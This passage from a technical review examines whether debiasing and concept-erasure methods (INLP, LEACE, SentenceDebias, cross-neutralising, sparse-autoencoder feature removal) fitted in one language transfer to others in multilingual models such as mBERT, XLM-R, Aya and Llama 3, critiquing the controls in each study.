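The German result is decent evidence that removing one language's gender direction changes mBERT's preferences in a closely related language. The evidence for successful transfer across four languages is much weaker than the 13% figure suggests.

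Zhou and Lu have a larger test set and more distant languages. They translated 1,042 pairs into Chinese, Russian, Thai and Indonesian with Google Translate, then applied SentenceDebias to XLM-R using English data, removing only the first principal component for each type of bias. The bias score fell by 22% in English, 38% in Chinese, 24% in Russian, 34% in Thai and 23% in Indonesian. They suggest the languages may share a bias subspace.

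Their score is the average absolute difference between the two sentences' scores, divided by the typical size of the scores. It measures how much the changed words affect the model's scores, whether or not the effect matches a stereotype. An edit that makes the last layer less responsive in general would lower this score in every language. That could be why the score falls more in Chinese and Thai than in English, where the direction came from. Removing a random high-variance direction would show how much of the fall is related to bias.

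### Debiasing in an aligned space

Peng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Multilingual LLMs in Cross-lingual Latent Space*, interpret the earlier results less favourably. They cite Reusens and colleagues as evidence that transfer is limited, and attribute the limits to imperfect alignment between languages. In Aya Expanse 8B, a multilingual text generator, sentence vectors cluster by language even when the sentences are translations of each other. They therefore map the vectors into a space where translations coincide, and debias them there.

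They build this space with an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. Training and debiasing work as follows:

1. Take 152,938 sentences from TED talks, each available in English, French, German and Dutch. Average Aya's last-layer token vectors to get one vector per sentence.
2. Pass each vector through an encoder that all four languages share. It has three layers and outputs 128 numbers.
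3. Pass the result through a separate three-layer decoder for each language.
4. For each pair of translations x and y, train the network to reconstruct x from x, y from y, y from x and x from y.
5. After training, encode a vector, apply INLP or SentenceDebias to the 128 numbers, and decode the result so that Aya can use it to predict words.

Reconstructing y from x trains the encoder to keep what the two sentences have in common. If this succeeds, a biography and its translation get the same code. The difference between the codes for women's and men's biographies is then the same in both languages, which meets the condition for erasure to carry over.

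Peng and colleagues used the test samples from Reusens and colleagues. The table gives the average distance of the stereotype scores from 50% across gender, race and religion when they fitted the debiasing method on English. "Direct" means they applied the method to Aya's own vectors.

| Tested on | Before | INLP, direct | INLP, aligned space | SentenceDebias, direct | SentenceDebias, aligned space |
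|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 14.2 | 13.6 | 7.5 | 11.4 | 10.0 |
| French | 16.9 | 15.3 | 10.6 | 16.1 | 9.4 |
| German | 11.4 | 13.3 | 6.7 | 11.7 | 6.9 |
| Dutch | 16.1 | 16.7 | 5.8 | 16.1 | 7.8 |

Across the three foreign languages, the average distance was 14.8 points before debiasing. It was 15.1 after direct INLP and 14.6 after direct SentenceDebias, so neither method had any useful effect. In the aligned space, INLP lowered it to 7.7 and SentenceDebias to 8.1. Debiasing in the other three languages gave broadly similar results, with reductions of up to 65%.

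These changes are much larger than those in mBERT. Peng and colleagues treat a distance above 12.5 points as significant, which is the one-sided 5% threshold for a single sample of 40 pairs. Their figures are averages over nine samples, so this threshold is stricter than necessary. If they calculated the distance for each sample before averaging, an unbiased model would average 6.3 points, and several of the results in the aligned space are close to that.

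It is less clear that the problem they solved was cross-lingual transfer. Direct INLP lowered the English distance by only 0.6 points even when English was the source language, so there was little effect to transfer to other languages.

The autoencoder may also change the scores without any debiasing. It compresses each vector to 128 numbers and rebuilds it, losing detail, and Aya predicts words from the rebuilt vector. In the aligned space, English INLP lowered the Dutch distance by 10.3 points and the English distance by 6.7. The larger drop in Dutch would be odd if it came from removing English bias, but reconstruction could explain it. Encoding and decoding the vectors without debiasing them would show how much reconstruction alone changes the scores, but Peng and colleagues do not report this control.

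They report that the edit changes scores on three English classification tasks by only 0.2 to 1.3 points. This rules out severe damage, but it is a weak check on sentence probabilities because classification needs much less detail than predicting every word.

Peng and colleagues also depart from the original CrowS-Pairs by comparing the probabilities of whole sentences, including the words that differ, which affects the gender scores. In one English pair, either Greg or Cynthia was a successful marijuana entrepreneur, and Aya may give the Greg sentence a higher probability partly because the name is more common. The German version uses Gregor and Magdalena and leaves out the marijuana, so the content of a pair can also vary between languages.

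If the improvement does come from debiasing, it shows that translations can help bring gender into a common space, but not that Aya already had such a space. The same issue arose with Zhao and colleagues' aligned word vectors.

### Editing a translation model's weights

The methods so far edit vectors, but Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025), in *Dual Debiasing*, change the model's weights. They also try to preserve factual gender, such as the fact that a king is a man, while removing stereotypes such as the association between salespeople and men. Their multilingual experiments use ALMA-R 13B, a version of Llama 2 further trained for translation.

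Their edit applies a modified version of LEACE to the feed-forward layers, the parts of the network that process each token's vector separately:

1. Write prompts that make the model choose a gender for a profession with no factual gender. For German, the model has to translate a sentence such as "The salesperson is not working today", and its first word must be "Der" (masculine) or "Die" (feminine). With 11 templates and 219 professions, this gives 2,409 prompts per language.
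2. For each prompt, record the vector u that enters the layer. Then find the output vector v that would make the gendered word most likely.
3. Do the same for 13 pairs of words with factual gender, such as "king" and "queen".
4. Calculate how the layer's output covaries with the stereotype signal and with the factual signal. Use a singular value decomposition to split the result into perpendicular dimensions.
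5. Remove the dimensions that carry stereotypes, but spare any in which the stereotype signal is small relative to the factual one. A threshold t sets how small it must be, and a higher t spares more dimensions.
6. Build this projection into the layer's weights.

If S is the layer's original weight matrix, the new one is

S′ = (I − W⁺P̃W)S,

where W is the whitening matrix from LEACE and P̃ projects onto the dimensions to remove. Limisiewicz and colleagues edit 11 layers in the upper-middle part of the model. The new weights then apply to every text, whatever its language.

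LEACE removes only one direction for a binary label, but here the label is a long vector, so the edit can remove hundreds of directions. In a comparable edit of Llama 2 13B with English prompts, Limisiewicz and colleagues removed 712 dimensions from one layer and spared 12. This eliminated 99.6% of the covariance with stereotypes, but also 69.4% of the covariance with factual gender.

Llama's choice between "he" and "she" changed in a similar way. The influence of stereotypes fell by 51% and the influence of factual gender by 36%, compared with 60% and 51% when the edit spared no dimensions. So dual debiasing protects some factual gender information but still loses a good deal of it.

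To test ALMA-R, they used WinoMT, a set of English sentences in which a pronoun reveals someone's gender. If a physician hires a secretary because "she" has too many clients, the physician is a woman, and a German translation should use the feminine form. The stereotype gap is the difference in F1, here on a scale from 0 to 100, between people whose gender fits the stereotype of their profession and people whose gender doesn't. The male–female gap is the difference in F1 between men and women. Both gaps should be zero. The table gives the results with t = 0.05.

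| Language of the prompts | Stereotype gap, German | Stereotype gap, Czech | Stereotype gap, Russian | Male–female gap, German | Male–female gap, Czech | Male–female gap, Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unedited) | 30.5 | 26.3 | 10.2 | 3.7 | 2.1 | 25.7 |
| English | 28.5 | 21.2 | 7.0 | 11.1 | 7.9 | 31.4 |
| German | 14.4 | 15.1 | 4.0 | 3.3 | 21.6 | 31.3 |
| Czech | 24.3 | 17.2 | 3.9 | 6.2 | 14.6 | 32.0 |
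| All three | 24.0 | 18.7 | 1.3 | 8.1 | 23.2 | 33.4 |

Every edit reduced the stereotype gap in every language. German prompts worked slightly better for Czech than Czech prompts did. No edit used Russian prompts, yet the Russian gap fell from 10.2 to 7.0 or less. Limisiewicz and colleagues take this as evidence that the languages share the encoding of bias.

The result for German prompts on German is doubtful because it is 14.4 in this comparison but 22.6 in the main results, with what appear to be the same settings. The male–female gap is 3.3 in both. If 22.6 is correct, the in-language reduction is about half as large as 14.4 implies.

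With German prompts, the male–female gap rose from 2.1 to 21.6 in Czech and from 25.7 to 31.3 in Russian, so the edited model may be falling back on the masculine more often in these languages. A model that gave every profession its masculine form would have no stereotype gap, provided that women made up the same share of both groups, but it would get every woman's gender wrong. Some of the transfer may therefore occur because the edited model relies less on the person's actual gender.

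Raising t to 1 preserves more of the factual signal. With Czech prompts, this lowered the Czech male–female gap from 14.6 to 7.2 but raised the stereotype gap from 18.0 to 22.4. The edits also reduced translation quality somewhat. With t = 0.05, ALMA-R's score on chrF, a 100-point measure of overlap with a human translation, fell from 58.1 to 54.8 for German and from 53.8 to 49.9 for Czech.

The experiment changes only the output language. The German and Czech prompts contain English sentences for the model to translate, as does all of WinoMT. The word "salesperson" always appears in English, so an edit that weakens the link between that English word and men would reduce stereotypes in German, Czech and Russian alike. Testing whether the languages share an encoding would require source text in different languages, for example by fitting the edit on German sentences and testing it on translations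 out of Czech.

### Why these results look better than the probe results

An edit can change a model's preferences without removing all the gender information. In the example of two tilted directions, suppose the output layer reads gender along the target language's direction, which has cosine c with the source direction. Removing the source direction then leaves a fraction 1 − c² of the signal that the output layer reads. A new probe can use a different direction and recover more.

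The table is for a hypothetical model with a stereotype score of 60%. Its preference in each sentence pair is the sum of a constant bias towards the stereotype, which depends entirely on the gender direction, and normally distributed variation from everything else in the sentences. The last column repeats the probe accuracies from the earlier example, where a probe scored 97.7% before erasure.

| Cosine between the two directions | Signal left for the output layer, % | Stereotype score after the edit, % | New gender probe, % |
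|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75 | 57.5 | 95.8 |
| 0.8 | 36 | 53.6 | 88.5 |
| 0.95 | 10 | 51.0 | 73.4 |
| 0.99 | 2 | 50.2 | 61.1 |

At a cosine of 0.8, the stereotype score falls to 53.6%, which is too close to 50% to distinguish with a few samples of 40 pairs. A new probe would still detect gender easily. The German scores in mBERT are therefore compatible with the failed removal of gender from biographies, even if English and German have clearly different gender directions. If the output layer instead reads gender along the source direction, the stereotype signal vanishes and the probe's accuracy is the same as before.

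The methods also differ in what they are meant to remove. SentenceDebias removes the main differences between swapped words, which can leave gender decodable even in the source language. Ravfogel and colleagues found this after a similar edit to English word vectors. Dual debiasing is meant to preserve factual gender, so it would be a sign of success if a probe could still detect it.

Researchers could connect the two kinds of evidence by running both tests on the same edited vectors. They could apply SentenceDebias, fitted on English, to mBERT, then score all 262 gender pairs in German and train a new gender probe on German biographies with the same projection applied. If the encoding is partly shared, the stereotype score should approach 50% while the probe stays well above the majority-class baseline. If it is fully shared, the probe should do no better after the English edit than after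 one fitted on German.

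## Part of speech in English, Italian and Greek

Gender is awkward to compare across languages because English, French and Spanish mark it on different words, and the biographies in each language describe different people. Part of speech avoids some of these difficulties. English, Italian and Greek all have nouns, verbs and adverbs. Universal Dependencies, a collection of hand-annotated texts in many languages, labels words in all three languages with the same 17 tags. Every word gets a tag, so a 24-word sentence supplies 24 labelled examples.

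Complete transfer is harder for part of speech than for gender because there are more classes. To erase gender in another language, an English eraser must remove only one difference between class averages, but the averages of 17 parts of speech can differ along up to 16 directions.

### Removing part of speech in English

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used INLP to remove 12 coarse part-of-speech tags from the last layer of English BERT. BERT's accuracy at predicting words fell from 94.1% to 61.9%, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 89.7%. BERT could see each word in this test, so they repeated it with the word hidden. Accuracy then fell from 57.0% to 33.3%, compared with 54.6% for random directions. The effect varied a lot between word classes:

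| Class of the hidden word | Before, % | After random removal, % | After INLP, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner | 82.3 | 83.5 | 16.6 |
| Conjunction | 78.0 | 72.9 | 4.3 |
| Particle | 96.4 | 95.7 | 18.7 |
| Pronoun | 70.3 | 61.9 | 33.2 |
| Adposition | 73.8 | 72.2 | 37.9 |
| Verb | 46.7 | 44.9 | 35.0 |
| Noun | 42.9 | 38.9 | 34.3 |
| Adjective | 46.4 | 42.6 | 34.6 |

Removing part of speech worsens BERT's predictions most for function words, probably because their classes are small. Part of speech narrows the candidates for a hidden word to a few if it is a determiner, but to thousands if it is a noun. After the removal, BERT often predicted content words in place of function words, such as "rotate" for "and". For 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, it predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the removal and 3,982 times afterwards.

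INLP removed 240 directions here, so some of the damage could be incidental. But gentler methods produced a similar pattern when Dobrzeniecka and colleagues reran the experiment. Mean projection and LEACE each lowered accuracy on determiners by 68 points and left accuracy on verbs unchanged. Accuracy on pronouns fell from 100% to exactly 50% with all three methods, which suggests that some classes in the rerun contain only a handful of test words, so the smaller differences mean little.

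A property can also be easy to decode without affecting word prediction. A linear probe was 85.1% accurate at detecting whether a word begins a phrase, against a majority baseline of 59.3%. But when Elazar and colleagues removed this information from the last layer, word prediction accuracy rose slightly, from 94.0% to 94.2%.

### Erasing it at every layer

Erasing part of speech at one layer does not prevent later layers from recovering it. Elazar and colleagues removed the coarse tags from one layer of BERT at a time and trained new probes on the layers above it. With the input words unmasked, the new probes scored only 6 to 13 points below normal when the removal was in one of the first seven layers, and 17 to 46 points below normal when it was in a later layer.

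Concept scrubbing, the procedure that *LEACE* introduced, deals with this by erasing the property at every layer:

1. Fit a LEACE eraser on the vectors that enter the first layer, and apply it.
2. Run the layer on the edited vectors, then fit a new eraser on its output.
3. Continue in this way to the last layer, so that each eraser also removes whatever the previous layer has reconstructed.

As described earlier, scrubbing part of speech made LLaMA 7B much worse at predicting text, while scrubbing random directions did not. This is stronger evidence that the model uses part of speech than removing it from the last layer alone would give, because scrubbing also removes it from the intermediate layers.

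*Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) tests whether scrubbing is complete, using grammatical relations instead of parts of speech. After scrubbing, linear probes on the encoder's final layer recovered almost nothing. Their highest accuracy was 9.7%, when all the relations were removed at once. Word-for-word translation from the same vectors became only slightly worse, so the edit left most of the words' meaning intact.

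### Cross-neutralising

The main cross-lingual experiment on part of speech uses cross-neutralising rather than INLP or LEACE. This method subtracts an average vector. Choenni and Shutova (2020) first used it on whole languages in *Cross-neutralising*. They built on work by Libovický, Rosa and Fraser, who had subtracted each language's average sentence vector, or centroid, from its sentence vectors and found that the language became much harder to identify. Choenni and Shutova instead subtracted one language's centroid from the sentence vectors of other languages.

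Choenni and Shutova trained small neural networks to predict 25 grammatical features of a language, such as whether the possessor comes before or after the noun, from mBERT's and XLM-R's sentence vectors. They trained on seven languages and tested on seven related ones, for example training on Portuguese and testing on Spanish. Subtracting the Spanish centroid from the other test languages' mBERT vectors lowered accuracy on possessor order by an average of 50 points in languages with the same order as Spanish, and raised it by one point in languages with a different order. They concluded that mBERT encodes such features jointly across languages.

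Starace, Papakostas and colleagues (2023), in *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories*, applied the same idea to classes of words. Their cross-lingual test works as follows, here with English nouns and Italian text:

1. Train a two-layer neural probe to tag parts of speech from XLM-R's word vectors. It tags 95.5% of words correctly in English, 97.4% in Italian and 97.9% in Greek.
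2. Average the vectors of all the English words that the probe tags as nouns. This average is the English noun centroid.
3. Subtract the centroid from the vectors of Italian words.
4. Run the probe on the shifted vectors and record how much its accuracy changes for each class of Italian word.

The table shows results for 11 of the classes when the centroid and the target words belong to the same class. The drops are relative, so a drop from 90% to 45% counts as 50%. The first language supplies the centroid and the second is tested.

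| Class | English → Italian, % | English → Greek, % | Italian → English, % | Italian → Greek, % | Greek → English, % | Greek → Italian, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective | 70 | 59 | 63 | 48 | 77 | 73 |
| Adverb | 90 | 75 | 88 | 85 | 78 | 85 |
| Auxiliary | 52 | 56 | 50 | 57 | 2 | 11 |
| Coordinating conjunction | 82 | 61 | 78 | 56 | 50 | 40 |
| Determiner | 35 | 9 | 9 | 49 | 13 | 58 |
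| Noun | 79 | 69 | 79 | 76 | 73 | 89 |
| Numeral | 78 | 69 | 61 | 84 | 39 | 54 |
| Pronoun | 73 | 37 | 22 | 34 | 26 | 74 |
| Punctuation | 14 | 46 | 100 | 100 | 91 | 7 |
| Subordinating conjunction | 42 | 9 | 61 | 17 | 63 | 81 |
| Verb | 67 | 34 | 81 | 42 | 94 | 81 |
| Average | 62 | 48 | 63 | 59 | 55 | 59 |

Starace and colleagues report an average of about 70% for English centroids applied to Italian, based on a selection of classes. Adverbs and nouns transfer well in all six directions, with falls of 69% to 90%. Determiners transfer worst on average, and Greek auxiliaries have almost no effect in English.

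A small fall doesn't necessarily mean that the languages encode a class separately. The probe's confidence in the class may be so high that the shift rarely changes the prediction. This could be why neither foreign centroid has much effect on Italian punctuation. Starace and colleagues also caution that a missing effect does not rule out joint encoding.

### Is Greek further away than Italian?

English centroids have a weaker effect on Greek than on Italian. Starace and colleagues suggest this could be because English is more closely related to Italian than to Greek. The other pairs only modestly support this explanation. Italian centroids lower accuracy by 63% in English and 59% in Greek, a small difference given how much the classes vary.

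Comparisons between centroids from different languages are less reliable. Starace and colleagues chose the best XLM-R layer for each language, then used the layer chosen for the centroid's language on both languages in a pair. English and Italian centroids used layer 9 and Greek ones used layer 12, and the method of combining word pieces also differed. The English and Italian auxiliary centroids lower accuracy on Greek auxiliaries by 56% and 57%, while the Greek centroid lowers accuracy on English auxiliaries by 2% and on Italian ones by 11%. The difference in layers may explain this asymmetry.

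Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on linguistic distance in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, which covers 15 languages but not Greek. Using one language, they searched for a single direction that controls a grammatical choice, such as whether a verb is singular or plural. They then took two sentences in another language that differ in this respect, replaced one sentence's component along the direction with the other's, and checked whether the model's prediction changed to match. The directions worked across languages in all four models tested, and worked better the more similar the two languages' syntax was. Whether the languages belonged to the same family predicted this less consistently.

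These experiments were swaps, so they show that a direction from one language can control the model in another, but not how much grammatical information would survive deleting that direction.

### Effects on other classes

A centroid mainly affects accuracy on the matching class. Averaged over every class that Starace and colleagues report, Italian centroids lower English accuracy by 63% on the matching class and by 9% on each of the other classes. Greek centroids lower Italian accuracy by 61% and 14%, respectively.

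Some of the spillover reflects grammar. Subtracting the English adjective centroid lowers accuracy on Italian adverbs by 47%, and adjectives also affect adverbs within each of the three languages. The centroid for subordinating conjunctions, words such as "because", affects Greek adverbs much more than Greek conjunctions. Subtracting the English centroid lowers accuracy by 63% on the adverbs and 9% on the conjunctions, and subtracting the Italian one lowers it by 68% and 17%. Words such as "when" can resemble either class, and the annotators may have labelled them differently in each language.

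Other spillover is hard to explain by grammar. Removing any English centroid lowers accuracy on Italian numerals, and removing the noun centroid lowers it by 48%. Removing the Greek centroid for subordinating conjunctions lowers it by 54%, as much as removing the Greek centroid for numerals. So part of the drop in the table's numeral row has little to do with removing numeral information.

One likely reason is that a class centroid is the sum of two parts: the average of all words in the language and the class's difference from that average. Subtracting the centroid therefore also removes the overall average, which is the same for every class. Starace and colleagues found that subtracting random vectors changes accuracy very little, but a random vector is unlikely to point along the overall average. A better control would subtract the average of all English words, or only the class-specific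 part of the centroid.

Differences in spillover between languages can have causes other than separate encodings. In a related test within each language, Starace and colleagues subtracted part-of-speech centroids before labelling grammatical relations. Subtracting the pronoun centroid lowered accuracy on subjects by 56% in English but by 5% or less in Italian and Greek. They found the weak effect surprising, but Italian and Greek usually omit subject pronouns, so fewer of their subjects are pronouns.

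### Why subtracting a centroid erases nothing

Projection removes each word's component along a direction, so words no longer differ in that direction. Subtracting a centroid moves every word by the same amount, which leaves the differences between words unchanged.

Suppose Italian nouns lie at 2 on a line and verbs at −2, and a probe classifies everything above 0 as a noun. Subtracting an English noun centroid of 3 moves the Italian nouns to −1 and the verbs to −5. The old probe now classifies every word as a verb, so its accuracy on nouns falls from 100% to 0%. A new probe with its threshold at −3 separates the two classes perfectly.

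The same holds in any number of dimensions. A linear probe gives class k the score wₖ·x + bₖ and chooses the class with the highest score. After one subtracts a centroid u, the score becomes

wₖ·(x − u) + bₖ = wₖ·x + bₖ − wₖ·u.

The last term is the same for every word, so raising each bₖ by wₖ·u restores all the original predictions. The neural probe that Starace and colleagues used has a hidden layer, but adjusting the biases of its first layer has the same effect. They record each class's accuracy separately, so shifting all the Italian words gives the same result as shifting only those of the class being scored.

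Starace and colleagues describe running their classifier again on the shifted vectors and don't mention retraining it, so it appears to have been frozen. The large drops in performance also suggest this, since a retrained classifier could exactly undo a shift that is the same for every vector. Choenni and Shutova state that they apply their already trained classifier.

With a frozen linear probe, the class whose score drops most is the one with the largest wₖ·u. Ignoring biases, the Italian probe would also assign the English centroid u to that class. Cross-neutralising therefore roughly tests whether an Italian probe would classify the average English noun as a noun. This is close to an ordinary test of probe transfer, and a probe can transfer between two languages even when their directions are too far apart for erasure in one to work in the other.

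A case that Choenni and Shutova describe fits this explanation. Their classifier wrongly predicted that Spanish marks yes-or-no questions with a special particle. When they subtracted the Spanish centroid, accuracy fell in languages that do use such a particle, rather than in those that form questions as Spanish does. They inferred that mBERT encodes the particle feature for Spanish. But a frozen classifier would behave this way whenever it places the Spanish centroid in the wrong class, whatever the reason.

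The results for English, Italian and Greek are reasonable evidence that the averages of many word classes point in similar directions across the three languages in XLM-R. They count against the languages having entirely separate encodings with unrelated directions, at least for nouns and adverbs. They don't show whether the encoding is fully or only partly shared, because the experiments didn't erase any part of speech.

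### The missing retrained test

No published study appears to have used INLP or LEACE to remove part of speech in one language and then trained new probes in another. *Is Probing All You Need?* (2023) uses a variant of INLP to remove tense, number, case and other grammatical features in English, Spanish and Hebrew, but its English and Spanish experiments use separate models, which don't share a representation space where transfer could be tested. *It's not Greek to mBERT* (2020) applies INLP to a multilingual model, but removes information about which language the text is in. Gonen and colleagues did run a cross-lingual test of this kind, but only for gender.

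The part-of-speech experiment would be easy to run on the same treebanks. One would fit LEACE to the English words, apply it to the Italian and Greek words, and train a new probe in each language. Erasers fitted directly to Italian and Greek would provide the benchmark. With 17 tags, LEACE removes at most 16 of XLM-R's 768 directions, and removing 16 random directions would delete only about 2% of the squared differences between classes on average. A large fall in accuracy would therefore be easier to interpret than one after 100 rounds of INLP. The Greek training set is the smallest, but its 1,662 sentences contain about 40,000 words, enough to estimate the averages of the common classes well.

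Because the English treebank mixes several genres, a further control could fit the eraser on some genres and test it on the others. If a new English probe recovers part of speech on the held-out genres almost as well as a new Italian probe does on Italian, the English eraser's failure in Italian has more to do with the kind of text than with the language.

Concept scrubbing could show whether the model uses the same part-of-speech directions in English and Italian. One would fit the erasers on English text, apply them at every layer while the model processes Italian text, and compare the increase in loss with the increase caused by erasers fitted on Italian. Function words would be the most informative, because predicting them in English depends most on part of speech.

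## Removing grammatical features found across many languages

Most of the experiments so far fit an edit on one language and test it on another. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, instead look for directions that matter in several languages, remove them, and test whether probes can still detect number, gender, tense and other grammatical properties. They report that the probes' performance falls to near chance across languages. By contrast, gender erasers fitted on one language's biographies mostly failed in the others. The two results don't conflict, because Brinkmann and colleagues chose the directions using data from the languages they tested, and apparently didn't retrain the probes.

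### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's vectors as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. For a vector x, the sum is

x = b + Σ fᵢ(x)vᵢ + ε(x).

Here b is a constant vector. Each vᵢ is a direction of length one, called a feature, and its activation fᵢ(x) is the amount of it that x contains. Activations are never negative, and for any given x, nearly all of them are zero. The error ε(x) is the part of x that the sum does not reproduce.

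The network learns the dictionary without labels. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total activation, so the network has to reproduce each vector with as few features as it can. The penalty on total activation also tends to make the remaining activations too small, so Brinkmann and colleagues use a gated version, which computes separately whether a feature is active and how strongly. After training, researchers work out what a feature represents from the words that activate it. In Llama-3-8B, for example, one feature is active on plural nouns in several languages.

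The dictionary has eight features for each dimension of the space. Llama 3's vectors have 4,096 dimensions, which gives 32,768 features, far too many to be perpendicular to each other. Removing a feature is therefore different from projecting out a direction. It normally means setting the activation to zero:

x′ = x − fᵢ(x)vᵢ.

This subtracts only the amount the autoencoder assigns to feature i, and other features can still point partly along vᵢ. Unlike LEACE, the edit doesn't guarantee equal class averages. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) uses erasure only to evaluate autoencoders and states that it does not aim to improve on the best erasure methods.

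Brinkmann and colleagues trained their autoencoders on 250 million tokens of mostly English text. To check them on other languages, they replaced Llama 3's vectors with the autoencoders' reconstructions and measured how well the model still predicted text. They scored the results on a scale from 0%, the performance with every vector set to zero, to 100%, the performance with the original vectors. The score was 92.6% for English and 92.9% for French, but 85.2% for Turkish and 81.2% for Chinese. The autoencoders therefore miss more of the information the model uses to predict Turkish and Chinese. Features that matter only in those languages are the most likely to be missing, which makes the encoding look more shared than it is.

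### Tracing a probe's decision to features

The experiment covers two models. Llama-3-8B learned from text that was more than 90% English, while the developers of Aya-23-8B designed it for 23 languages, including Arabic, Hindi, Japanese and Turkish. Brinkmann and colleagues took sentences in those 23 languages from Universal Dependencies and kept the grammatical concepts that the annotators had marked in at least six of them. They then selected features as follows:

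1. Add up the middle-layer vectors of all the tokens in a sentence. Train a logistic regression on these sums to predict whether a concept, such as the past tense, is present. Each concept gets a separate probe in each language.
2. Estimate how much each feature affects each probe's score.
3. Keep the 32 features with the largest effect on each probe.
4. Count a feature as multilingual if it is among the top 32 for the same concept in at least two languages.

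The second step uses attribution patching, which multiplies the change in a feature's activation by the gradient of the score. In a deep network this is only an approximation, and Brinkmann and colleagues improve it by computing the gradient at ten points. With a linear probe on the same layer as the autoencoder, however, it is exact. If w is the probe's weight vector and Fᵢ is the total activation of feature i over the sentence, then

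score = Σ (w·vᵢ)Fᵢ + terms that do not depend on the activations.

Setting feature i to zero lowers the score by exactly (w·vᵢ)Fᵢ. A feature therefore ranks high if it is strongly active and points along or directly against the probe's direction.

Adding the vectors up instead of averaging them could let a probe use sentence length to predict past tense. A long sentence is more likely to contain a past-tense verb, and any feature that is active on most words also has a larger total in a long sentence. If probes in every language relied on such a feature, it would count as multilingual even if it had nothing to do with tense.

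On average, two concepts have only 13.9% of their multilingual features in common. If length were the main signal, probes for different concepts would rely on largely the same features, so length may account for some of the shared features but probably not most of them. Singular number and masculine gender have a larger overlap of 40.6%, which Brinkmann and colleagues attribute to words such as French "il" (he) that express both.

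### How much the languages share

For a single concept, the overlap between languages reaches 50%, measured as the number of features common to all the languages' lists divided by the number that appear in any of them. Two lists of 32 reach 50% when they share about 21 features, while two random lists from this dictionary would almost never share even one. Comparing different concepts gives a more demanding baseline, because some features are active so often that they affect many probes. The overlap between different concepts averages 13.9%, which suggests that such features explain only a small part of the overlap between languages.

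One feature is among the most influential for grammatical gender in all 15 languages that have gender. The overlap between languages is higher for concepts that occur in more of them, such as number. The two models show similar amounts of overlap, with a few exceptions such as negation. Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that a model doesn't need balanced training data to develop shared grammatical concepts. This is plausible, but both autoencoders learned from the same mostly English text, which could make the models look more alike.

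The two-language requirement is lenient. A feature that matters only in Spanish and Portuguese counts as multilingual, and each language added to the study gives a feature another chance to qualify. Brinkmann and colleagues report that the number of languages per feature roughly follows a power law, so most features matter in a few languages and a handful matter in nearly all. Many of the features shared by only a few languages are probably shared by similar ones. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2026) compares 57 languages and finds that those with similar syntax share more of the units involved in subject–verb agreement.

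Autoencoders also find features that belong to one language. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) found in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* that removing such features harms the model in that language and barely affects the others. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports that people can interpret language-specific features. Cohere Labs Community's *Inside Tiny Aya* studies a small model built for more than 70 languages, and classes about 76% of the features as universal and only a small group, mostly Irish and Welsh, as language-specific. These figures cover the whole dictionary, so we can't tell from them whether the past tense, for example, has its own features in Italian.

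### Removing the multilingual features

Brinkmann and colleagues tested the probes after removing all the monolingual features, all the multilingual ones, or the most multilingual quarter. They chose that quarter by ranking features by the number of languages in which they mattered and the average size of their effect. In Llama 3, the probes' average performance fell to 61% when all multilingual features were removed and to 64% when only the top quarter was.

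The paper doesn't report how many features were removed, but the selection rule limits the number. With 15 languages and 32 features per language, the lists for one gender value have 480 entries in total. Each multilingual feature appears in at least two lists, so there are at most 240 of them, and at most 60 in the top quarter. Removing 240 random directions out of 4,096 would delete about 6% of the squared difference between two classes on average, so the number of directions alone is unlikely to explain a large fall.

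Whether 61% is "near chance" depends on the majority baseline, which the paper also doesn't report. If half the sentences contain the concept, the baseline is 50% and the probes still detect something, but if 60% contain it, they detect almost nothing. The 61% is also an average, so accuracy could be well above it for some concepts or languages.

Removing four times as many features made only a small difference (61% versus 64%), so Brinkmann and colleagues infer that the most widely shared features account for most of the probes' behaviour. But if the baseline is near 60%, the difference may be small because the probes' scores could not drop much further.

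The only control is removing the monolingual features, and the comparison isn't equal. Suppose 24 of the 32 features on the Italian list for past tense are multilingual and eight are monolingual. Removing the multilingual features takes away 24 of the Italian probe's most influential features, while removing the monolingual ones takes away eight. Other languages' monolingual features aren't on the Italian list, so removing them should have little effect on the Italian probe. The multilingual removal would then harm the probe more even if every feature on its list mattered equally. The 24 to eight split would itself be evidence of sharing, but it is visible in the list before any features are removed.

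A better control would remove the same number of features from each probe's list, with the same total effect on the probe's score. Randomly chosen features would be too weak a comparison, because most features are inactive on any given sentence and removing them changes nothing.

### Why removal seems to work here

The most important difference from the biography experiment is probably the probe. Brinkmann and colleagues tested their probes before and after the removals and mention no retraining, so the probes appear to have been frozen. They had also chosen which features to remove based on their effect on those same probes. Some drop in performance was therefore almost certain.

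The concepts may still be decodable, though. Brinkmann and colleagues report that a few features account for most of the effect on each probe, but many others have small effects. These weaker features remain unless they reach a top-32 list. Any grammatical information in the reconstruction error also remains if the edit leaves the error unchanged. A retrained probe could combine the weaker features with this information.

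The choice of features also made the test easier. Gonen and colleagues fitted each eraser on one language and tested it on another without using the second language's labels. Brinkmann and colleagues chose features using labels from every language they tested. A feature is on the Turkish list because it affects the Turkish probe, and it counts as multilingual if it is also on at least one other language's list. They held out no language, so they couldn't test whether the features would work in a language that wasn't used to choose them. Even with retrained probes, the result would show only that removing what several languages share can hide a concept in those languages, not that one language's data are enough to find the right directions.

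It's harder to say whether grammatical features are easier to remove across languages than the gender of a person in a biography. Grammatical gender is one of the concepts in this experiment, but its labels describe word forms rather than people. Articles and endings may give the model a more uniform signal than a biography's mix of pronouns, names and occupations. The experiment can't test this explanation because it reports averages over concepts and includes no non-grammatical attribute for comparison.

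Researchers could address both problems by choosing features using 22 of the languages, removing them from sentences in the remaining one, and training a new probe on that language. They could also fit LEACE separately on each of the 22 languages, remove all the resulting directions together, and compare the results to see whether the autoencoder finds anything that class averages miss.

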